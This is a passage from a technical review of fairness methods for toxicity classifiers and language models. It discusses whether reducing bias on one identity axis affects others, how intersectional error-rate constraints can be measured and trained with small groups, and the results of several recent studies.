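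Good evidence for learned clusters would therefore show that clusters formed on one dataset reappear on others, with different classifiers and different random starting points. It would also show that a classifier trained with constraints inside those clusters makes fewer mistakes on the worst-served groups than one trained with constraints inside the axes, while flagging about the same number of comments. None of the studies above made this second comparison. Until somebody does, fixed axes have the practical advantage that a developer cannot redraw them after seeing the results.

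### Newer models

The premise that bias differs from one identity to another is weaker for the better language models than it was for DistilBERT. All four models that Wang and Song tested had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck, which limits how large the gaps between groups can be. The miss rate for women was above the average of the seven groups by 7.1 points for Hy4 Preview, 3.8 for DeepSeek Flash, 1.4 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.5 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The last two would meet the 2-point tolerance that Cheng and colleagues used, even though the average covers groups from several axes. So on simple sentences, a model can come close to a uniform standard for women without any fairness constraint.

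Results on other material are less encouraging. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on hate speech, asking them to adopt various political personas. The target group affected performance more than the persona did. As noted earlier, GPT-5-mini had a much lower F1 for texts about Black people than for texts about Christians.

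Zhang and colleagues also tested models on newer forms of hate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, had an F1 of 81.9 on anti-Asian hate that emerged during the pandemic but 40.8 on hate based on age. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected only 3% of the age-based hate. The models may interpret such posts correctly but not classify them as hate speech. Wang and Song saw something like this when they gave Hy4 Preview a definition that did not list immigration status. Its excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its output attributed some of the misses to immigrants not being on the list.

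Differences of this kind can be reduced with little new data. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts about six new topics, including age, and trained an existing hate speech classifier further on them. The gap between its best and worst topics halved, from 36 points of F1 to 18. The gap seems to reflect a shortage of suitable training data more than a permanent difference between identities, so a developer could try to correct it before deciding which groups to exempt from comparison.

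None of these studies tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026, so the remaining differences may be smaller than reported. But websites will probably keep using small classifiers for much of this work because they are faster. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeBERTa-v3 processed 520 texts a second on one graphics processor, about 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6. For small classifiers, differences between identities are still large enough to matter, even if grouping identities by gender, race and religion only roughly shows where those differences are.

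## Whether reducing one bias raises another

Reducing bias on gender, race and religion in one training run takes more labels and constraints than treating a single axis. The extra work is worthwhile only if the axes interact, since otherwise a developer could treat the three separately and lose nothing. Reducing bias on one axis can lower or raise bias on another, an effect called spillover. In the half of their 2022 study that used Jigsaw comments, Cheng and colleagues found that constraints on gender alone also lowered bias on race and religion. They reported harmful interactions only in the other half, which dealt with word embeddings.

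### How hard debiasing works

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. Cheng and colleagues trained word2vec, an older embedding program, on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit posts and comments. Such embeddings reproduce stereotypes in the text they are trained on. In a well-known example, embeddings trained on news articles place "programmer" closer to "man" and "homemaker" closer to "woman".

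They treated the embeddings with hard debiasing, a method that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced for gender in 2016. It works as follows:

1. The developer lists sets of words that differ mainly in the identity, such as "she" and "he".
2. The program subtracts each set's average vector from the vectors of its words, which leaves mostly the difference in identity.
3. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The top k directions, b_1 to b_k, make up the bias subspace. Cheng and colleagues used two directions for each identity.
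4. Words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", lose the part of their vector that lies in the subspace.
5. Paired words such as "woman" and "man" keep opposite positions inside the subspace but become identical outside it, so that a neutral word is equally far from both.

For a word vector w, the fourth step is

w_B = Σ (w · b_i) b_i

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

where w_B is the part in the subspace and the division restores the vector to length 1.

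A developer who treats several identities at once needs one subspace that covers them all. Cheng and colleagues built theirs by putting the directions for all the identities side by side, which gives six directions for gender, race and religion. They had considered averaging the separate subspaces but worried that this would blur what is unique to each identity, the same concern that led them to within-axis constraints.

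A small example shows why it is better to remove bias directions separately than to remove their average. Suppose the gender and race directions are perpendicular, and a word has a gender component of 1 and a race component of 0. The average direction lies halfway between the two. Removing it leaves the word with a gender component of 0.5 and a race component of −0.5, which halves the gender bias but creates a race bias. Removing the two directions separately leaves both components at 0.

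Placing the directions side by side can overcorrect when they are not perpendicular. If the gender and race directions are 60 degrees apart, a word that lies on the gender direction also has a race component of 0.5. The formula subtracts the overlap twice, so the race component becomes −0.5 instead of 0. A developer can prevent this by making the directions perpendicular first. Cheng and colleagues do not mention doing so, although they report that their three subspaces intersect.

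### The results for word embeddings

Cheng and colleagues measured bias with the mean average cosine distance (MAC). The cosine distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 for words whose vectors point the same way and 1 for unrelated words. MAC averages this distance over pairs of a group word, such as "Muslim", and a word that should have no connection to it, such as "terrorist". Cheng and colleagues interpreted a higher score as less bias.

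| Treatment | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.892 | 0.859 |
| This identity alone | 0.695 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| This identity, after gender | | 0.892 | 0.865 |
| This identity, after race | 0.654 | | 0.865 |
| This identity, after religion | 0.654 | 0.889 | |
| This identity, after both others | 0.655 | 0.891 | 0.865 |
| Jointly with gender | | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Jointly with race | 0.695 | | 0.940 |
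| Jointly with religion | 0.790 | 0.940 | |
| All three jointly | 0.794 | 0.880 (not significant) | 0.930 |

Treating one identity changed no untreated identity's score by more than 0.002, so reducing one bias did not noticeably raise another here.

Cheng and colleagues found the harm when they treated identities one after another. Treating gender bias improved the gender score from 0.623 to 0.695 on the original embeddings, but only to 0.654 on embeddings already treated for religion. Treating racial bias second did not improve the race score. The researchers also used the embeddings to complete analogies of the form "man is to X as woman is to Y". After sequential treatment, the top five results included "chairman" for man and "secretary" for woman, while gender treatment alone and joint treatment produced the same word for both.

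Cheng and colleagues suggest that the subspaces point in opposite directions, so that successive removals cancel out. This is doubtful, because removing a vector's component along a direction has the same effect as removing its component along the opposite direction. The scores also fit poorly with any explanation based on how particular identities relate. Gender scored 0.654 whether race or religion was treated first, although they report that the gender subspace is closer to the race subspace than to the religion subspace. Treating both race and religion first did not make the score worse. The loss seems to come from running the procedure a second time, regardless of which identity was treated first.

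Joint treatment did better than sequential treatment in all but one comparison, though its advantage over treating an identity alone was less consistent. The gender score rose to 0.790 when Cheng and colleagues treated gender jointly with religion, but stayed at 0.695 when they treated it jointly with race. Treating all three identities together brought no measurable benefit for race. The race score was 0.880, below the 0.892 of the untreated embeddings, and they marked this result as not statistically significant.

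MAC is also an odd measure of bias because it never compares one group with another. If "man" and "woman" are both at a distance of 0.6 from "nurse", the average is 0.6. If "man" is at 0.9 and "woman" at 0.6, the average rises to 0.75, which counts as less bias even though the stereotype is stronger. A joint treatment also removes four or six directions, while a treatment for a single identity removes two, and removing more directions could by itself push words apart. Removing the same number of random directions would have been a useful check. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that the treated embeddings remained about as useful for three standard language tasks, including labelling parts of speech.

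The experiment gives some reason to treat identities jointly rather than in sequence. It has little bearing on how strictly a classifier should compare them, because hard debiasing involves no error rates or reference rate, and Cheng and colleagues did not test the averaged subspace as an alternative.

### Eleven methods on data about people

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested spillover more broadly in a software engineering study, *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. They applied eleven fairness methods to five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit default and (in two datasets) healthcare use. Each dataset records two protected attributes, sex and either race or age. They applied each method to one attribute and measured how the gap on the other changed, using four types of model and three measures of fairness. This gave 120 scenarios per method, each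 averaged over 20 runs.

The table shows how often a method widened the gap on the attribute it did not treat, and how often that increase was both statistically significant and large.

| Method | How it works | Gap widened | Large increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds artificial training examples to balance the groups | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
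| Meta fair classifier | Optimises a fairness measure during training | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting | Gives training examples different weights | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| MAAT | Combines models trained for accuracy and for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | Changes some decisions to equalise both error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all eleven | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

The average of 57.5% is not far above chance, because a method with no real effect on the second attribute would widen the gap in about half of the scenarios. The 29.1% of scenarios with a large increase are better evidence of harm, and five of the eleven methods account for nearly 90% of them. Equalized odds processing, the method closest in aim to a constraint on error rates, caused the least harm. Spillover therefore depends heavily on the method, and the risk for constrained training may be well below the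 average.

Chen and colleagues explain the high figure for reject option classification by who receives the uncertain decisions. When the method is used to reduce sex bias, these are often non-white men and white women, who each belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. The method rejects more of the non-white men and accepts more of the white women, which narrows the gap between the sexes but widens the gap between the races.

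### When spillover helps and when it harms

The same thing can happen in a toxicity classifier. In the invented example below, each combination of race and gender has 100 harmless comments, and each cell shows how many of them the classifier wrongly flags. The gaps are differences in false positive rate, in percentage points.

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Gender gap | Race gap |
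|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A after gender treatment | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Classifier B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B after gender treatment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both classifiers, the treatment closes the gender gap by unflagging 20 harmless comments about men. In classifier A, these comments are all about white men, which opens a race gap that didn't exist before. In classifier B, they are all about black men, so the race gap closes too. Closing one gap helps close the other when the same mistakes contribute to both, but widens it when the easiest fix is to correct mistakes about only some of the groups on the other axis.

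Either a uniform or a within-axis constraint on race would have prevented the harm in classifier A. After the gender treatment, the false positive rate is 5% for white people and 15% for black people. The overall rate and the rate for the race axis are both 10%, so both groups fall outside a 3-point tolerance under either rule. The developer would have to find another solution, such as unflagging 10 comments about white men and 10 about black men. Harmful spillover is a reason to include every axis in the training, but not to prefer one reference rate over the other.

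Chen and colleagues also looked at whether the correlation between two attributes predicts this harm. They coded the advantaged group on each attribute as 1 and the disadvantaged group as 0. They expected less harm where the attributes were positively correlated, because helping the disadvantaged group on one attribute then tends to help the disadvantaged group on the other. As expected, the gap tended to widen in a smaller share of scenarios when the correlation between attributes was higher (r = −0.64). But this result rests on ten tasks from five datasets, and the correlation between attributes was close to zero in all of them, ranging from −0.07 to 0.10. The two healthcare datasets had almost the same correlation, yet methods that targeted sex bias widened the race gap in 74% of scenarios in one and 49% in the other.

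When Chen and colleagues treated two attributes instead of one, the average loss of accuracy across the eleven methods rose only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%. The average loss of F1 roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%, and they warn that studies reporting only accuracy would miss this. Most of the extra F1 loss comes from a single method, Prejudice Remover, whose loss grew from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without it, the averages would be about 0.6% and 0.9%, so treating a second attribute need not make a model much worse if the method is suitable.

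They did not test sequential treatment because they expected the second treatment to undo the first. Reweighting for race, for example, would replace the weights chosen for sex. In the embedding experiment, however, the identity treated last did badly. The two accounts differ, but both favour treating the identities together.

### Side effects in language models

Two studies have tested whether reducing one bias in a language model affects others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two remove a bias direction from the model's internal activations, much as hard debiasing does for word embeddings. One adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and the fourth, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights. Each experiment targeted gender, race, religion or profession bias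 and measured the effect on all four.

The measurements came from StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, and 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one. The benchmark combines them as

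ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50,

so that a coherent model with no preference scores 100.

The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores on untargeted dimensions became significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. On average, targeting race lowered the combined score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession, while targeting profession lowered it by 3.16 for profession.

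These results look more like general damage than like bias moving from one identity to another. A treatment that makes its intended target worse is a poor treatment, and the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score on its target in 72.5% of runs, while the other three techniques did so in 35% to 45%. The three largest helpful side effects also came from BiasEdit, but in one of those cases the language modelling score dropped by more than 20%, and a model that can no longer distinguish sense from nonsense may well show fewer stereotypes.

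Religion had both the most helpful and the most harmful side effects. Chand and colleagues think this may be because models learn about religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and occupations. They also suggest the small size of the test as a possible explanation. StereoSet has 976 usable examples for race but only 78 for religion. If the model changes its preference on one of those 78, the stereotype score moves by 1.3 points, and with a language modelling score of 90, the combined score moves by about 2.3. Two such changes would move the combined score by more than any of the average effects above.

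To remedy this, they suggest treating the dimensions one at a time, starting with those that depend least on the others. The embedding results give little reason to expect this to work.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about gender only, which clearly reduced the models' gender bias. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. One question describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is a bad teacher. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no evidence and the correct answer is "Not answerable". The clear version mentions that the female teacher had bad reviews.

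With both kinds of question combined, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When the two kinds are scored separately, however, accuracy fell in some cases. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and the gender row uses questions that were not in the training data.

| Attribute | Mistral, ambiguous | Mistral, clear | Llama, ambiguous | Llama, clear | Qwen, ambiguous | Qwen, clear |
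|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +10.8 | +29.6 | +19.8 | +10.6 | +0.6 | +8.1 |
| Race | +6.6 | +25.5 | +11.6 | +3.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +23.5 | +2.4 | +17.2 | +2.8 | +7.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 | +26.7 | −4.0 | +9.1 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | +33.2 | −5.6 | +12.6 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | +25.1 | −14.3 | +20.3 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Llama also lost accuracy on disability and sexual orientation. The reported fall of 2.1 points for Qwen on sexual orientation is probably a misprint, since the model's other scores imply a fall of about 0.2. Results were better for the axes in the Jigsaw experiment. Training on gender improved every model's accuracy on race in both kinds of question, and accuracy on religion never fell.

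Accuracy fell on the ambiguous questions about physical appearance but rose sharply on the clear ones. The models seem to have become more likely to name a person, which helps when the text identifies one and hurts when it does not. This resembles lowering the threshold of a toxicity classifier. Paraschou and colleagues measured only accuracy, and a wrong answer to an ambiguous question can either follow a stereotype or go against it. Their results therefore show that the models made more unsupported guesses on questions about appearance, but not how many of those guesses were prejudiced.

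Some of the improvement may also be superficial, because Mistral often failed to answer in the required format before training and failed much less often afterwards. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing on the same benchmark makes it hard to separate learning about fairness from learning how the questions work.

Both studies support checking for bias on every axis after reducing it on one, and doing so in more than one kind of case. Neither study included a model trained on several axes at once, so they cannot show whether joint mitigation would have avoided the losses or which comparison between groups it should use.

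### Generalized prejudice as an explanation

Cheng and colleagues looked to social psychology to explain why biases might be correlated. Generalized prejudice is the tendency of people who devalue one group to devalue others too. *Generalized Prejudice* (2016), a handbook chapter, reports that one underlying factor accounts for more than half of the variation between people in negative attitudes towards immigrants, women, gay people, and old, overweight or disabled people. In a 1946 study, participants' ratings of real groups correlated with their ratings of groups the researcher had made up, such as "Pireneans".

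The finding on generalized prejudice concerns differences between people, whereas spillover is a change within one model after a treatment. Generalized prejudice could affect the training data if, for instance, the same hostile writers attack several groups in similar words. But a developer can't use it to predict what will happen to errors about race when a constraint changes errors about gender. A simpler possible explanation for the Jigsaw result is that the constrained models flagged fewer comments of every kind.

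A closer human parallel would be a treatment for one prejudice that also changes another, and psychologists have some evidence of this. *Intergroup Contact Effects via Ingroup Distancing among Majority and Minority Groups* describes "secondary transfer effects", in which contact with one group goes along with better attitudes towards unrelated groups. In four European countries, for example, people who had friends in a minority also felt more positive about groups that did not live in their country. This is an association, and it may arise because friendlier people both make more minority friends and feel more positive about other groups. *Tolerance by Surprise* still lists generalized tolerance towards multiple groups among the biggest challenges for research on reducing prejudice, which suggests that the benefits do not spread reliably.

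Prejudices are not all positively correlated. Brandt and Crawford (2019), in *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice*, note that research on generalized prejudice has mostly asked about disadvantaged groups. Some well-known patterns reverse when a wider range of groups is included. Conservatives express more prejudice towards groups they see as left-wing, and liberals towards groups they see as right-wing. *The Structure of Prejudice and Its Relation to Party Preferences in Belgium* notes that many studies find a single factor, but others find clusters of prejudices, such as separate clusters for old and new immigrant groups in Norway.

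Robin Bergh and Mark Brandt asked Americans how warmly they felt about roughly 40 groups, in a study Bergh describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Prejudices fell into three sets. The largest covered marginalized groups, including Muslims, Jews, Black people, poor people and gay people. Another covered privileged and conservative groups, such as upper-class people and Republicans. The third covered unconventional groups such as atheists and Democrats, and people who liked those groups tended to dislike Christians.

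Prejudices cluster across the axes that a within-axis constraint keeps separate. Attitudes towards Muslims correlate more strongly with attitudes towards Black people than with attitudes towards Christians. If generalized prejudice explained why a classifier's biases move together, it would give little reason to treat race and religion separately. The theory also predicts only positive correlations between prejudices against marginalized groups, so it cannot explain the losses that Cheng and colleagues found when they debiased word embeddings for one identity after another. They present those losses as a complement to the psychological theory, but the losses could be a side effect of running the same procedure twice, which would require no theory of prejudice.

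## Whether intersectional constraints can be measured and trained

The main practical objection to intersectional constraints is that a developer cannot constrain a model's error rate for a group without enough data to measure it. Ten identity attributes with two values each produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, many of which will appear in few comments or none. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) shows how quickly groups shrink in a standard census dataset. Dividing it by gender leaves at least 9,216 people in each group. Adding nationality (American or not) reduces the smallest group to 963, and adding race reduces it to 5.

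### How many comments a false positive rate needs

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of the harmless comments about a group in a test set. The third column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the group's true false positive rate (FPR). The last column gives the chance that the measured FPR would differ from the reference rate of 10% by more than 3 percentage points even if the group's true FPR were exactly 10%.

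| Harmless comments | Wrongly flagged | Confidence interval | Chance of a false violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3% to 30% | 71% |
| 200 | 20 | 7% to 15% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 9% to 11% | under 0.01% |

If each of the 1,024 combinations had 20 harmless comments, a perfectly fair classifier would seem to violate a 3-point tolerance for about 730 of them. A constraint applied during training would then push the model to correct differences due only to chance.

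Measuring an FPR of 10% to within 3 points takes about 380 harmless comments. By the earlier estimate, the Jigsaw test set has roughly 300 comments about black women. If 30% of those are toxic, about 210 are harmless, just over half the number needed. The false negative rate (FNR) is harder to measure, because only about 90 comments would be toxic. If the classifier misses half of them, the margin of error is about 10 points, five times the tolerance that Cheng and colleagues used.

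Researchers often deal with small groups by merging them. Foulds and colleagues combined Native Americans with "other" in their census experiments because both categories had so few people. Merging makes the estimates more stable, but a constraint on the merged group no longer protects Native Americans in particular.

### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues designed a training method that does not need a list of groups to check. Its constraint is

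α_g × |FPR − FPR_g| ≤ γ for every group g,

where α_g is the share of all comments that are both harmless and about group g, and γ is the tolerance. The reference is the overall FPR, so this is a uniform rule extended to combinations.

With many attributes, there are too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding an unfair group is equivalent to a prediction problem. If a program can predict from identity labels alone which harmless comments the classifier will flag, those labels define a group with an unusual FPR. This prediction problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but standard learning methods often find good solutions on real data.

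Training is a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a classifier for accuracy alone.
2. The auditor considers the average behaviour of all the classifiers so far and searches for the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds γ, the auditor puts a penalty on that group.
3. The learner averages the auditor's penalties from all rounds and trains a new classifier that minimises errors plus penalties.
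4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 for thousands of rounds. The final system picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

The penalties change the weight of each mistake. Suppose a group makes up 5% of harmless comments and has an average penalty of 2 because its FPR is too high. Wrongly flagging a comment about that group now has a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 2.9 instead of 1, while wrongly flagging any other comment has a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. The learner only solves an ordinary classification problem with weighted mistakes, so it doesn't need a gradient for the FPR.

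Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game gets close to the best fair solution in a reasonable number of steps if both players can solve their own problems perfectly. They tested a simpler version that is only guaranteed to reach that solution eventually. They used it to train a model to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, with fairness constraints on every group that a linear rule could define from 18 attributes, most of them racial. Predicting a low rate everywhere would be wrong for 30% of communities. The model's error was about 12% when the largest weighted gap was 0.025, and about 21% when the auditor found no gap at all. Removing the last of the measured unfairness therefore halved the model's advantage over predicting a low rate everywhere. These results come from the training data, so results on new communities could be worse.

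As Gohar and Cheng objected, weighting by size leaves tiny groups unprotected. If 210 of the 60,600 Jigsaw test comments are harmless and about black women, the group's weight α_g is about 0.0035. A classifier could flag all 210 and still satisfy the constraint with γ = 0.005.

The weighting makes gaps easier to estimate, because a weighted gap is a proportion of the whole dataset and every comment helps to estimate it. For a given precision, the amount of data needed grows with the number of attributes (10) rather than with the number of combinations (1,024). However, the measure is reliable for small groups only because it gives their gaps very little weight.

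### Differential fairness

Differential fairness requires that, for every outcome, the ratio of its probabilities for any two combinations of identities stay between e^−ε and e^ε. These limits do not depend on group size, so small groups get the same protection as large ones. If a developer applies the rule only to harmless comments, the ratio for the outcome "flagged" compares false positive rates. The rule has no reference rate, but it is closer to a uniform constraint than to a within-axis one because it compares black women with white men as well as with white women.

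Rates of 10% and 5% have a ratio of 2, so ε must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Rates of 2% and 1% require the same ε, although they differ by only 1 percentage point. When error rates are low, a ratio rule is therefore much stricter than a fixed tolerance in percentage points.

Ratios also break down when a count is zero. If a classifier flags 200 of 2,000 harmless comments about one group and none of 20 about another, the ratio is infinite. Foulds and colleagues describe a simple remedy, which adds a small number a to the count of each outcome. With two outcomes, the smoothed rate is

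(flagged + a) / (comments + 2a).

With a = 1, the smaller group's rate becomes 1/22, or 4.5%, and ε is 0.79. With a = 0.1, the rate is 0.5% and ε is 3.0. The second result looks far worse, although the classifier made the same mistakes in both cases. A group with no comments has a smoothed rate of 50% whatever the classifier does. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues argue in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) that with many attributes the measure becomes uninformative, because its value mostly reflects the choice of a.

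A better remedy is to use data from related groups. Foulds and colleagues estimate the rate for each combination of identities with a statistical model that starts from the separate effects of gender, race and nationality. The estimate for black women moves away from that starting point only as far as the data on black women support. This should work well when the effects of different identities mostly add up, as many did in the study by Rahul and colleagues, but it could hide a real interaction in a small group.

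The model's gains over raw counts were modest. With a tenth of the census training data, its average prediction loss across combinations was 0.438, compared with 0.458 for raw counts. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the losses were 0.672 and 0.675. A simpler model that allowed only separate effects had a loss of 0.681 on COMPAS, which was worse than raw counts.

### Multicalibration

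Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed at about the same time, applies to scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups, including combinations. Kearns and colleagues describe it as the calibration counterpart of their measure. The training algorithm for multicalibration depends on solving a similar search problem.

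Multicalibration compares each group's scores with how often that group's comments are actually toxic, so it needs no common reference rate and avoids the choice between uniform and within-axis constraints. But it does not equalise error rates when base rates differ. It also needs even more data, because each group's comments must be divided by score. Splitting 300 comments about black women into ten score bands would leave an average of 30 in each.

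### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Four recent methods take different approaches to small groups, and they also differ in their reference rates.

| Method | What each group is compared with | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Post-processing of language models (2025) | Weighted average FPR of all religious subgroups | Within-axis |
| Mixed-integer optimisation (January 2026) | Overall FPR | Uniform |
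| Significance-aware training (November 2026) | Everyone outside the group | Uniform |
| Fair reward models (February 2026) | One chosen group | Uniform, with a separate tolerance for each group |

The 2025 method is the only one of the four that its developers tested on toxic comments. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) wanted to make fair classifiers from closed language models such as GPT-4o, whose weights outside developers cannot access. They ask the model whether a comment is toxic and then, in one question per religion, whether it mentions Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism. They feed the model's probabilities for each answer into a small classifier, which they train with an existing fairness algorithm.

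Their measure groups comments by the religions they mention. Five religions form 31 subgroups of one or more, and a comment that mentions three religions counts in seven of them. The reference is the average FPR across these subgroups, weighted by the number of harmless comments in each, and it excludes comments that mention no religion. The method covers overlaps within one axis, such as comments about both Jews and Muslims, but in this experiment it did not cover combinations across axes, such as comments about black women.

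Xian and colleagues report the loss in accuracy as a curve for each model and algorithm rather than a single figure. Across five datasets, the fairness algorithms generally gave better trade-offs than mixing an unconstrained classifier with one that gives every comment the same label. On Civil Comments, leaving out the five questions about religion did not worsen the results, so a developer might get the same result with one question per comment.

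The most accurate classifier had a total weighted gap of only 0.7 percentage points on Civil Comments, so there was little measured unfairness to remove. The figure is small partly because the measure multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of all comments. If those shares added up to 15%, for example, the average gap would be nearly 5 points. A comment also counted as toxic if even one annotator had marked it so, which makes the results hard to compare with those of Cheng and colleagues.

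Němeček and colleagues tried to improve on the auditor in the earlier game, whose search can miss the worst group. They used mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems where some variables must be whole numbers, such as a verdict of 0 or 1. Given enough time, it can prove that no better solution exists. Their weighted constraint comes from Kearns and colleagues and uses the overall FPR as the reference.

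The solver starts with no fairness constraints. Whenever it finds a candidate classifier, a second search looks for a group that violates the tolerance. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that group and continues. On five sets of American census data, this never required constraints on more than 47 groups, although one dataset had 56 million possible combinations.

Němeček and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as modest and sometimes negligible. The classifiers met the tolerance almost exactly on the training data, and on new data the largest weighted gap was mostly less than 1.5 times the tolerance. They also searched for the same kind of unfair groups as Kearns and colleagues, and consistently found larger violations than the original auditor did. A classifier that passes the original audit may therefore still be unfair by that audit's standard.

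These results come from linear models trained on 10,000 people with a time limit of four hours, so the full method would be hard to apply to a large neural network. The search for unfair groups could still be used with other kinds of training. The small number of constraints is partly a result of the weighting. With a tolerance of 0.01, which was used for four of the five datasets, a group with less than 1% of the data can never violate the rule.

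To handle small groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead proposes penalising only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about a group and 10% of all others. With 20 comments about the group, the margin of error is about 17 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap, so there is no penalty. With 200 comments, the margin is 5.5 points and the penalty applies to the remaining 4.5. With 2,000 comments, it applies to about 8 points. Training then includes the kind of statistical test that Ferrara recommended for audits.

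This protects some groups that weighting by size would leave out. If a classifier flagged all 210 harmless comments about black women, the evidence of a gap would be overwhelming, and the penalty would apply to nearly all of it even though the group is tiny.

The experiments compared each group's recall with everyone else's, though the method can also cover the false positive rate (FPR). One test used census data on 4,522 people and 228 overlapping groups averaging 20 people each. The next table compares methods that reduced the statistically significant part of the gaps by at least half. AUC is in percent.

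| Training method | Prediction loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Significance-aware | 0.383 | 88.2 |
| Penalty on every measured gap | 0.411 | 86.2 |
| FAIRRET, first version | 0.427 | 85.6 |
| FAIRRET, second version | 0.462 | 84.6 |

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports that the significance-aware models had close to the same loss as an unconstrained model. This was clearest on a German credit dataset that had almost no statistically significant gaps to begin with. The loss stayed at about 0.53, the same as with no fairness penalty, even when the penalty had a large weight. Without the significance threshold, the penalty also tried to correct random gaps, and the loss rose to about 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every case a probability of 50%.

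The method can still leave real gaps uncorrected when there is too little data to confirm them, which is most likely in the smallest groups. The training also does not adjust for the number of groups tested. With 228 groups and a 5% significance level, about 11 would show a statistically significant gap by chance even if the model were perfectly fair.

It may also take a lot of computation to run on large neural networks. The program calculates the gaps over the whole training set in each pass because small batches are too noisy. A batch of 128 Jigsaw comments would contain a comment about black women only roughly half the time.

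*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies fairness constraints to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. Developers use these scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Comparing every pair of 1,024 identity combinations would take 523,776 comparisons. Choi and colleagues instead compare each combination with a single anchor combination, which would take 1,023.

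Each group i has its own tolerance γ_i. If groups i and j are within γ_i and γ_j of the anchor, they can differ from each other by at most γ_i + γ_j. A developer could set a tight tolerance for a vulnerable group and a looser one for a group that is harder to classify. The anchor should be a large group, since any error in estimating its rate affects every comparison. The theoretical guarantee also depends on the size of the smallest group, which must be four times as large to halve the part of the error due to limited data.

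They trained reward models for three small language models and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. A constraint that equalised average preference scores across groups reduced the bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3 and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen 2.5. Changes in accuracy ranged from −0.7 to +4.4 percentage points. A version based on equalized odds reduced bias less, to 13.0, 10.9 and 10.9 respectively, and changed accuracy by up to 1.9 points in either direction.

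The constraints may not account for all of these improvements, because Choi and colleagues compared their models with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without constraints. The scores are averages over the whole benchmark, so they do not show results for particular combinations of identities. The version based on equalized odds separates answer pairs by whether the reward model ranked them correctly, whereas ordinary equalized odds would separate them by their true label, so it does not test for equal error rates in the sense used for toxicity.

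### Designs between the extremes

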